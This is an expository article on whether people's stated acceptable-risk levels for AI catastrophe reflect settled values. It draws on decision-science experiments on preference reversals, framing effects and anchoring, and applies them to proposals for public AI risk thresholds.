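# Constructed preferences and the instability of stated acceptable-risk levels

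## What an acceptable-risk level is and why the public is asked for one

An acceptable-risk level is the highest probability of a harm at which people should still accept the activity that causes it. Safety engineers and regulators have used such numbers for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares these figures with the practice of companies that build frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Those companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger specified safeguards once a model performs well enough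 at a dangerous task. These thresholds do not specify how likely a harm is or how likely it is allowed to be.

Some researchers want a number for how much AI risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) observes that much of the danger could come from a small number of high-stakes decisions inside a few companies, and draws on other industries to work out how explicit limits on risk could guide those decisions. Someone has to choose the limit, and one proposal is to ask the public. Psychologists who study decisions have reason to be wary of the answers, because people often form such preferences while answering, and the number they give can depend on how the interviewer words the question. It is therefore unclear whether the public's answers can settle how much AI risk is acceptable, or whether experts' answers would be any steadier.

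### What a respondent has to fill in

To answer the question "What chance of an AI catastrophe would you accept?", a person has to decide, perhaps without noticing, which outcome it refers to, what period it covers, what they would get in exchange, and what the alternative is.

"Catastrophe" could mean a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month, or human extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the smaller its probability must be before anyone may disregard it. A respondent who follows this rule will give very different numbers for the hospitals and for extinction without any change in values. Specialists also disagree about what makes a catastrophe an AI catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records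 in prediction contests), some respondents thought AI was so entangled with every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a disaster without it. Others considered the non-AI routes substantial risks in their own right and saw AI's part as smaller.

The period matters because a constant annual risk *p* accumulates over *n* years to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. "One percent a year" from 2026 to 2100 comes to about 52% in total, while "one percent by 2100" is a total risk of 1%. A respondent who says "one percent" when the question doesn't specify a period could mean either.

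Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what people get in return. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) challenged the idea of a "de minimis" risk, one so small that it needs no further thought, and argued that people should consider a technology's risks together with its benefits. Few people would want to treat an AI system that writes advertising copy the same as one that cures most cancers, even if both carried the same probability of disaster.

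Respondents most easily overlook the alternative. Refusing a risky AI project might mean that nobody builds it, that someone builds it ten years later, or that a less careful rival builds it. Companies face a version of this problem when they report "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues document that developers have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models as baselines. The same model may add almost no risk to a world that already has a competitor's model, but a good deal to a world that has neither.

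### Estimates and tolerances

A question about acceptable risk is also easy to confuse with a question about expected risk. A *risk estimate* is a judgment of how likely a harm is. That likelihood is a factual question, even if it is hard to settle, and events can count for or against the estimate. A *risk tolerance* is the highest probability of the harm that someone says is acceptable, given what people gain by accepting the risk.

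Suppose two neighbours both think advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. One would accept a risk of up to 10% because AI might cure diseases, and wants development to continue. The other would accept no more than 0.1% and wants it to stop. They agree on the facts, so a better forecast would reconcile them only if it fell below 0.1% or rose above 10%. Now suppose both would tolerate 1%, but one estimates the risk at 0.2% and the other at 20%. They again want opposite policies, but in this case evidence about AI could reconcile them.

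Much of the published material on AI catastrophe consists of estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgments from more than 270 experts, including probabilities of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if the world adopts pragmatic mitigations. The specified period and scenario make these answers far more definite than answers to a question that specifies neither, but they don't show how much risk the same experts would accept.

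People often infer how much risk someone would tolerate from how much risk they estimate. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, an estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilization-level catastrophe. It objects that someone who believes this should not compare AI with cars and airplanes, as Amodei did in testimony to Congress. The objection has force, since no regulator would license an aircraft at those odds. But the estimate alone does not show what risk Amodei would tolerate. Someone who builds AI believing the risk is 10% may tolerate that risk, or may think it would be even higher if others built AI first. Telling which requires knowing what that person thinks would happen otherwise.

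The two kinds of judgment are harder to separate in practice than in the example of the neighbours. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) urged participants in risk debates to separate issues of fact from issues of value, but warned that a clear-cut separation is often impossible, in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. People's beliefs shape their values, which in turn shape which facts they look for. For example, a forecaster who counts only deaths as catastrophic, and leaves out the permanent loss of self-government, has made a value judgment before estimating any probability.

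### Options, not levels

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and their co-authors had a more basic objection to the search for an acceptable level. They classed acceptable-risk problems as decision problems, which require a choice between alternatives. Because that choice depends on which alternatives, values and beliefs people bring to it, they concluded that no single all-purpose number expresses acceptable risk for a society. The book that grew out of this work, *Acceptable Risk* (1981), is usually cited for the point that people accept options, and that risk is one feature of the option they take. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus has accepted the convenience of driving and its chance of a fatal crash together.

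A little algebra shows how much hangs on this. Let *B* be the value of going ahead with an AI project if all goes well, *L* the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and *A* the value of the best alternative, which for simplicity carries no risk of catastrophe. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability will go ahead when

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* ≥ *A*, which is the same as *p* ≤ (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *L*).

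The right-hand side is that person's risk tolerance. If *B* is 10 and *L* is 990, in whatever units the person likes, and the alternative is the status quo, with a value of 0, the tolerance is 10/1000, or 1%. If the alternative is instead a slower and safer project that would deliver nine-tenths of the benefit, *A* is 9 and the tolerance falls to 0.1%. If holding back would mean that a rival builds something worse, which the person values at −40, the tolerance rises to 5%. The "acceptable level" varies by a factor of fifty across these cases, even though the person's view of the benefits and of the catastrophe stays the same.

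People need not reason by expected value, and many would refuse to put human extinction on the same scale as cheaper medicine. But their tolerance for a risk still depends on the alternatives if they would accept it when nothing better is available and refuse it when something better is.

Respondents can give different acceptable-risk levels in two surveys without being confused. If one survey is about AI that ends disease and the other is about AI that automates offices, they have good reason to give different numbers. Differences are troubling when the outcome, period, benefit and alternative are the same in both surveys.

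### The authority claim

The case for asking the public starts with distrust of the other groups that could set the level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that setting risk tolerances cannot be left to industry alone, because risk appetite differs so much between sectors, institutions and countries. It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that US safety thresholds for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants came largely from broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and that AI thresholds require the same.

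This leads easily to a stronger position, the *authority claim*, which holds that lay people's answers should settle how much AI catastrophe risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. Writers seldom set out the argument step by step, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. Experts are the best available judges of how probable an AI catastrophe is.
2. Whether a given probability is acceptable is a value judgment, on which technical expertise gives nobody special standing.
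3. Laypeople are competent to judge values.
4. Therefore the answers that laypeople give, when asked what probability they would accept, should govern.

A recent article, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), comes close to this pattern. It reports a survey in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel treats that expectation as the limit on acceptable risk, compares it with experts' forecasts of the probability of catastrophe, and calculates the gap in the title. From this comparison, Noetel concludes that AI poses risks far beyond what the public will tolerate and that Australia should regulate. The calculation requires a good deal of conversion, because the article gives the aviation standard as a risk of death per flight and as deaths per year, but the expert forecasts as probabilities of catastrophe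 by 2100. Noetel also argues separately that regulation would build the trust people need before they adopt AI, which could be true even if the 4,000 figure were wrong.

The premises have respectable support. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues held that there are no value-free processes for choosing between risky alternatives, and that the search for an "objective method" is doomed. Fischhoff later argued that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. The 1980 report was more guarded about the experts' role, since even the most knowledgeable specialists may understand a new hazard incompletely, and outsiders may know things about it that the specialists do not. That is a reason to consult laypeople on the facts as well, but it barely weakens the rest of the argument.

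The conclusion goes further than most of these sources do. The 1980 report recommended that the public and its representatives take a constructive part in decisions, to make the results legitimate and easier to carry out. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* describes deliberation in legislatures and agencies, where people could ask what an option was for and propose a different one. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input, such as panels of different interest groups. A person can support all these forms of public involvement and still doubt that the median answer to a survey question should set a limit.

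### The hidden premise

To get from its third step to its conclusion, the argument needs the unstated assumption that the number a person gives reflects a value the person holds. Someone can be competent to judge values and still give a number that does not reflect one. Most parents know that their children's safety matters more to them than a pleasant holiday, but very few could name the highest probability of a fatal crash they would accept for the drive to the coast. A parent who did name one when pressed by an interviewer might have had no such figure in mind before being asked.

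Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that illustrates three views of whether people have values before they are asked for them. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who applied the joke to values, compared the first view to taking a body temperature, in that the value exists and people report it as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. They compared the second to reciting the multiplication table. On either of these views, the authority claim can rest on a value that already exists. On the third view, people commonly produce the value in the course of answering, and Tversky and Thaler judged that this view best fits the research they had reviewed.

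A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering a question, using the cues at hand, rather than retrieving it ready-made. Slovic rejects the alternative view, that people simply read what they want off a "master list". The book *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) adds that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. The theory applies less to familiar choices. Someone who has drunk both tea and coffee for thirty years can say which they prefer without constructing much. Slovic has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. Choosing a tolerable probability of AI catastrophe fits that description at least as well, since almost nobody has had to name one before and nobody has learned from experience whether a previous answer was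 wise.

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a respondent has a master list of preferences, but they can test for one by checking whether the respondent's answers meet two requirements that should hold for any report of a settled preference.

*Description invariance* requires that two wordings of the same facts lead to the same choice. A person who would approve an AI project with "a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe" should also approve it when it is described as having "a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe". Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, count two wordings as the same if people recognise them as equivalent when they see them side by side, so the test does not depend on the researcher's opinion about what ought to matter. People who recognise the equivalence should make the same choice whichever version they are shown on its own.

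*Procedure invariance* requires that equivalent ways of asking (choosing, pricing, rating) give the same ranking. Slovic illustrates this with two stones. The heavier one comes out heavier whether one compares them on a pan balance or weighs each on a sliding scale and compares the readings. To test procedure invariance for AI risk, one could ask people for the highest risk they would accept from a fast development programme, and then let them choose between that programme at a 2% risk and no programme. Someone who names 1% as the limit and then chooses the programme violates procedure invariance.

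Laboratory experiments have found that people violate both requirements, often by wide margins. Kahneman and Tversky called invariance "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible" and reported that sophisticated respondents violate it as often as naive ones.

Such failures threaten the hidden premise. If a person already holds a value and the question only draws it out, two equivalent questions should get the same answer. When the answers differ, at most one can be accurate, and the answers do not show which. A larger sample would average out random differences, but wording effects push many respondents in the same direction, so it only measures more precisely what people say to that particular wording. If policy is based on such an answer, whoever wrote the questionnaire holds some of the authority meant for the public.

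The same difficulty arises in medicine on a smaller scale. Under the model of shared decision-making, the physician supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values, the same division of labour that the authority claim proposes for experts and the public. According to Slovic, the philosopher D. MacLean responded that if patients construct their preferences while the physician informs them and frames the options, the usual rationale for the model fails, because the physician has helped make preferences that were supposed to come from the patient alone. MacLean called for a more involved and interactive process, in which physicians help to construct preferences consciously and without dominating the patient. He did not want to hand the decision back to the physician.

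A failure of invariance also does not show that people have no values about catastrophe. A respondent may be certain that extinction would be worse than any delay and still have no number for the risk they would accept. How much the missing number matters for policy depends on whether answers move far enough to change how they compare with the forecast risk. The forecasts that Noetel cites put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. If rewording a question shifts the typical tolerance over the same period from 0.001% to 0.1%, the tolerance rises a hundredfold but the forecast risk still exceeds it. If rewording shifts the tolerance from 1% to 15%, the forecast risk is too high under the first wording and acceptable under the second.

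## Laboratory experiments on how preferences are formed when people are asked

People with settled preferences should rank two things the same way whether an experimenter asks them to choose between the two or to put a price on each. Psychologists began testing this with simple bets, which leave little room for misunderstanding because the player knows every outcome and its probability. The experimenter can also pay out real money.

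### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

The best-known test took place on a balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran a gambling game for ten weeks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, offered players pairs of bets such as this one:

- **High-chance bet:** an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
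- **Big-prize bet:** a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

On average, both are worth 9 chips:

(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9

In the first part of the game, players chose one bet from each pair. In the second part, they saw every bet again on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it back to the dealer. A spin of the roulette wheel then determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the player had to play it. Under this rule, players did best by naming the price they really thought a bet was worth. A player who thinks a bet is worth 9 chips but asks for 12 will miss an offer of 10, and one who asks for 6 may have to sell it for 7.

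Slovic reports that players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often but priced the big-prize bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the high-chance bet, 87% wanted more money for the big-prize bet. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the high-chance bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. It violates procedure invariance because players rank the same two bets in opposite orders when choosing and when pricing.

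Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern, because careless players should make errors in both directions. Of the 255 times players chose the big-prize bet, they then priced the high-chance bet higher only 25 times (10%). Lichtenstein and Slovic did not ask anyone the same question twice, so they could not measure how much answers vary at random. But they argued that no reasonable rate of error would explain an imbalance this large.

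Players might also have inflated their prices because they had come to gamble, and a high price made them likelier to get to play. Ten more pairs of bets help to rule this out. These swapped the wins and losses, so that players could expect to lose, and a player's price was usually the amount they would pay to avoid the bet. Someone eager to gamble should have offered little. Yet in 76% of the cases where players had chosen the bet with the large possible loss, they then offered more to avoid that bet than to avoid the other. This evidence is weaker, since Lichtenstein and Slovic had to exclude 182 of the 530 pairs of responses, mostly because players had priced one bet as attractive and the other as unattractive.

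The same two psychologists had first found the pattern in three laboratory experiments, described in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. They proposed that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the probabilities and the possible loss, but adjust too little. They therefore set a high price on a bet with a prize of 79 chips even when they will probably not win it. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and focus more on the chance of winning.

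This inconsistency can cost people money. For example, a player might value the big-prize bet at 20 chips and the high-chance bet at 10, but prefer the high-chance bet when choosing between the two. An experimenter can sell the player the big-prize bet for 20 chips, exchange it for the high-chance bet, and buy that back for 10. The player has then lost 10 chips and owns no bet. According to Slovic, some participants in the early studies kept answering this way, and experimenters could repeatedly take money from them without anyone playing a bet.

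### Economists try to explain it away

Economists did not welcome preference reversal, because economic theory assumes that people choose what they most prefer. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that the results, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even the simplest choices.

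Grether and Plott worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts. Participants might have had too little money at stake, been bargaining when they named a price, had no way to say that they liked two bets equally, or behaved oddly because they knew that the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott changed the incentives, let participants express indifference, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions, but preference reversals remained common. Slovic recounts that other economists then raised the payoffs, or put the money on a desk in front of the participant, and still found a substantial number of reversals.

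In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman worked out where the inconsistency comes from. A player might price the big-prize bet at 20 chips and the high-chance bet at 10 but choose the high-chance bet. The experimenters picked a sure amount between the two prices, such as 15 chips, and had the player choose between it and each bet. A player who takes 15 chips over the big-prize bet has overpriced that bet, having valued it at 20. A player who prefers the big-prize bet to 15 chips and 15 chips to the high-chance bet has circular preferences, because that player also chose the high-chance bet over the big-prize bet. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, prices were inconsistent with choices, and overpricing of the big-prize bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that the price was too high to fit the player's choices, not that the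 choices were right.

Further experiments suggested that people give more weight to a feature when they have to answer in the same units as that feature. The rate of preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were cinema passes or restaurant dinners instead of money, so that prizes and prices were no longer in the same units. Reversals also occurred without risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

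### Lives against money

The *prominence effect* is a related discrepancy, in which people give the most important feature of an option more weight when they choose than when they fill in a number. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic demonstrated it in 1988 by asking people to compare two road safety programmes, X and Y. Programme X would save more lives, but it would cost $55 million, and more per life saved than Y. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents chose X.

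Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and had to supply a value that made the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they would choose. For example, someone who wrote $40 million for the missing cost of X should reject X at $55 million. On this reasoning, only 4% favoured X.

Saving more lives is a good reason to choose a programme, and an easy one to give to other people. People can choose on that basis without deciding how much money a life is worth. Those asked to fill in a missing cost had to make that calculation, and they were willing to spend much less to save lives. Slovic reports similar results on various other problems. In a study by Irwin and colleagues, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference in this way.

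The prominence effect is directly relevant to questions about acceptable risk. A respondent who names the highest tolerable probability of an AI catastrophe adjusts a number until the project is just acceptable, much as respondents in the road-safety problem adjusted a cost, whereas one who says yes or no to a project with a 1% risk is making a choice. If avoiding catastrophe is the prominent feature, people should be stricter when they choose than when they name a limit. The road-safety experiment did not test this, and the gap for AI could be much smaller than the one between 67% and 4%.

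### The disease problem

Both preference reversal and the prominence effect arise when the experimenter changes the task. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by redescribing the same outcomes while the task stays the same. In Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the main example is a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes:

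- **Programme A:** 200 people will be saved.
- **Programme B:** a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, and a 2/3 chance that nobody will.

A second group of 155 students saw the same programmes described by the number of deaths:

- **Programme C:** 400 people will die.
- **Programme D:** a 1/3 chance that nobody will die, and a 2/3 chance that 600 people will.

In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups to choose between programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first group could choose to save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The second group had the same options, described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that no one would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome,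 compared with only 22% in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the difference with *prospect theory*, which they had developed to describe how people make risky choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a *reference point*. The word "saved" encourages them to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, whereas "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count victims as losses. Each additional life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before.

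*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, in which a gain of *x* has a value of *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has a value of −2.25*x*^0.88. If people weight these values by the stated probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so they would prefer the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths have a value of about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths about −418, so they would prefer the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but these formulas alone are enough to reverse the preference.

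Another of their experiments used a two-stage game. Players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they could have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. A different group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the same overall odds as in the two-stage game, and 42% chose the $30. People in the first group apparently ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain. Questions about AI can have the same structure. People asked "If AI systems develop hidden goals, how much risk would you accept?" may ignore the chance that AI systems never develop such goals.

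### How well the disease problem has held up

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the wording of the disease problem matters, but found a smaller effect than the original gap of 50 percentage points. The latest large study, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), involved 1,697 US adults and four scenarios, about disease, drought, investment and wildfire. With the usual wording, the gap between the two versions was 24 points.

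The usual wording is flawed because it describes all the outcomes only for the gamble. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. An earlier experiment by DeKay and Dou, reported in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024), showed that the effect could grow, vanish or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mentioned. When DeKay described both options completely in the later study, the gap shrank to 10 points but remained statistically significant, contradicting many small earlier studies in which complete descriptions seemed to remove it.

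| Study | Chose the certain option when the wording stressed gains | Chose it when the wording stressed losses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeKay, complete descriptions | 75% | 65% | 10 |
| DeKay, usual wording | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Meta-analysis from 1999, as given by Kühberger | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% | 50 |

When a decision is made by majority vote, the level of support under each wording matters as much as the difference between wordings. The majority switched sides when the wording changed in the original experiment and in the meta-analysis of more than 40 studies, but not among DeKay's respondents, even with the usual wording.

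*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports a replication that found hardly any effect. In the autumn of 2020, 1,000 Americans were given a version about COVID-19 restrictions, and the gap was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They may have had firmer views after months of debate about such policies. But Gaines had also rewritten the "saved" version to mention "200 of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the options were equivalent. Other researchers also ran the problem during the pandemic. Of the 11 estimates that Gaines compares with this one, none was as large as the original effect, but most were at least as large as the effect in Many Labs, a project in which 36 teams repeated well-known experiments.

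Kühberger puts the typical effect at about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. The effect was the same size in Many Labs and in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. A meta-analysis that corrected for journals' preference for positive results found a slightly smaller effect, 0.52. The effect is therefore real and widespread, but quoting 72% and 22% as typical exaggerates it about twofold. Part of this smaller, typical effect comes from incomplete descriptions, and people who infer something from what a description omits are not necessarily being irrational.

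### Prices from a social security number

People may also base an answer on a number unrelated to the question. In an experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase, and the rules gave them a reason to answer honestly.

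Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The digits were an *anchor*, a starting number that influenced the later answer, although the students had no reason to think it was related to the product. The size of the gap is uncertain because each fifth had only about eleven students, but students with higher digits tended to offer more for all six products.

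The students still ranked the products sensibly, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They apparently knew which they liked more, but not how much either was worth to them in money. Ariely and his co-authors called this combination "coherent arbitrariness", because the first answer may be arbitrary but later answers are consistent with it.

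They found the same effect with an experience that has no market price. Students at MIT listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine further trials, in which they named their own price for hearing noises of different lengths, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. The students knew what they were pricing, and the anchor's influence did not fade over the trials.

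Answers to a survey about AI could be misleadingly orderly in the same way. Respondents might say they would tolerate a lower probability of human extinction than of a cyberattack on hospitals, and a lower probability of the cyberattack than of a week without email. Many readers would take this sensible ranking as evidence that the numbers were meaningful, even though every number could have been higher if the first question had mentioned 10% instead of 0.1%.

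### Discovered, constructed or only basic

Slovic took results like these as evidence that people construct preferences with whatever method suits the task, which is why their answers differ between tasks. They might start from a prominent number and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, or rearrange the problem until one option looks better in every respect.

In 1996 Plott proposed that people do have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. On this view, preference reversals occur because people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first. Their answers become consistent as they gain experience, see the consequences and have a reason to care.

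Market experiments offer some support for Plott. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect people's decisions inside and outside markets. Slovic credits them and another team with finally eliminating reversals, in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that Grether and Cox reduced them. Practice without correction seems to do much less. A complete game in the Las Vegas casino lasted one to four hours, and seven of the 44 players who finished one were casino dealers. Even so, players who had chosen the high-chance bet still usually reversed their preference.

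Even complete consistency after training would not show that people had discovered a preference they already had. Someone who loses money whenever two answers conflict will learn to make them agree, and can do so by changing either one. A better test is whether people who start from different numbers settle on the same value. In the noise experiment, each group instead became consistent around its own anchor. This supports the view that preferences are constructed, although the students faced no penalty for keeping a poor first answer.

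Sometimes it is obvious which answer was a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman gave people two decisions side by side, and 73% chose a pair of options that together offered a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Another available pair offered the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When a different group saw the two pairs with the sums already done, all 86 people chose the better one. But someone who chooses the safer road programme and then fills in a figure that implies a preference for the cheaper one can see only that the answers conflict, because neither programme is better in every respect.

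Economists are still looking for a general way to tell which risky choices are mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods: identifying specific misconceptions, measuring people's confidence in their choices, and checking whether people behave the same way in related problems that have a correct answer. The methods disagreed about which choices could be improved and which attitudes to risk were legitimate. So even if people have true preferences, researchers have no agreed way to recognise them.

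In 1991, Fischhoff described a range of positions on how much people already know about what they want, which can vary by question. At one end, people have fully articulated values and can answer whatever an interviewer asks. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. In between, they have thought through some aspects of an issue but not others.

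This fits the evidence better than either general theory. The students who valued the keyboard above the trackball had a clear ranking but no definite price in mind. Regular buyers of keyboards might have had both. Most people are probably like the students when they think about AI catastrophe, with a clear ranking of outcomes but no number attached.

### From casino chips to catastrophes

Players in these experiments gave inconsistent answers even though they knew the odds, understood the prizes and often had money at stake. People asked about acceptable AI risk have none of these advantages, so there is little reason to expect their answers to be more consistent.

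The casino experiment does not show whether people think harder when more is at stake, because players could choose chips worth up to $5 and none chose any worth more than 25 cents. The largest loss in a completed game was $82.75. Kühberger describes a study that multiplied the stakes in framing problems by factors from 0.1 to 10, with baselines that included 600 human lives, and found that the framing effect generalised well. In the pandemic survey, Gaines found a framing gap of about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 and 6 points among those who did not. The first group had 134 members, so the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that personal experience of a deadly threat protects people from framing. All these questions about lives were hypothetical, and none involved the end of humanity.

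The size of these effects in the laboratory is a poor guide to their size on questions about catastrophes. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets of equal average value, and when a person likes two options about equally, a small influence is enough to reverse the preference. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices, and that an anchor matters when it falls inside the range. If people also have a range of tolerable risks, anchors and wording will determine whether a person accepts an AI project only if the forecast risk falls inside that person's range, and experiments with bets for chips don't measure how many people this applies to.

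People also cannot learn their tolerance for catastrophe the way traders learn to set consistent prices. The traders lost money when their prices were inconsistent and could try again in the next round. A society that accepts too high a risk of extinction may get no feedback until the catastrophe happens, when it is too late to try again.

The casino bets also used probabilities of at least 1 in 12, far above the limits that safety regulators use. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people generally give low probabilities too much weight but are erratic with probabilities close to zero, which they may either exaggerate or ignore.

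## Experiments on how small probabilities are worded

Suppose that AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, and that this risk never changes. Over a century, the total risk is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.

With 8 billion people alive, the annual risk also amounts to

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths a year.

The same risk can sound more or less tolerable depending on how it is worded. "1 in 10,000 a year" sounds remote, and "1% a century" perhaps a little less so. "800,000 deaths a year" sounds like losing a city the size of San Francisco every year.

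People can have good reasons to react differently to the three wordings. Expected deaths are an average, and in almost every year this risk would kill nobody. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years needs more information than the average. Someone else might accept the risk for one year, planning to reconsider, but refuse to commit to it for a century. But if the question makes clear that the risk will last a century either way, the yearly and century figures contain the same information, and description invariance requires the same answer to both.

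Psychologists have studied similar changes of wording in descriptions of the risks from car accidents, floods, medicines and a chemical plant. Many of these experiments measured only how large a risk seemed to people, which may not show whether they would accept it.

### One trip or 40,000

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts prevent injuries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that motorists were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about 1 in 3.5 million trips ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But an average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving, which raises the chance of a fatal accident to about 1% and of a disabling injury to about 33%.

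The researchers gave the single-trip figures to one group and the 40,000-trip figures to another. The 79 participants, mostly students, had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. In the single-trip group, 10% thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. In the 40,000-trip group, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the 40,000-trip group.

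Besides giving the groups different figures, the researchers told the first that wearing seat belts was "just not necessary" and the second that it was "quite important", so the experiment does not separate the effect of the figures from the effect of the advice. With about 40 people in each group, the 24-point gap in support for a law has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The researchers did not check whether participants went on to wear their seat belts.

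Later, both groups saw both sets of figures, each with its argument, and 80% found the lifetime version more convincing. If most people who compared the two versions still favored the lifetime one without the advice, that would be a reason to use the longer period in surveys.

The period also matters for floods. A 1% annual chance of a flood comes to about 26% over 30 years. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found in two studies that people perceived more danger when given the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over a single year. The studies were about how fear affects the perception of risk, so they support the seat-belt result only for perceived danger. Someone who finds a flood plain more dangerous might still buy a house there.

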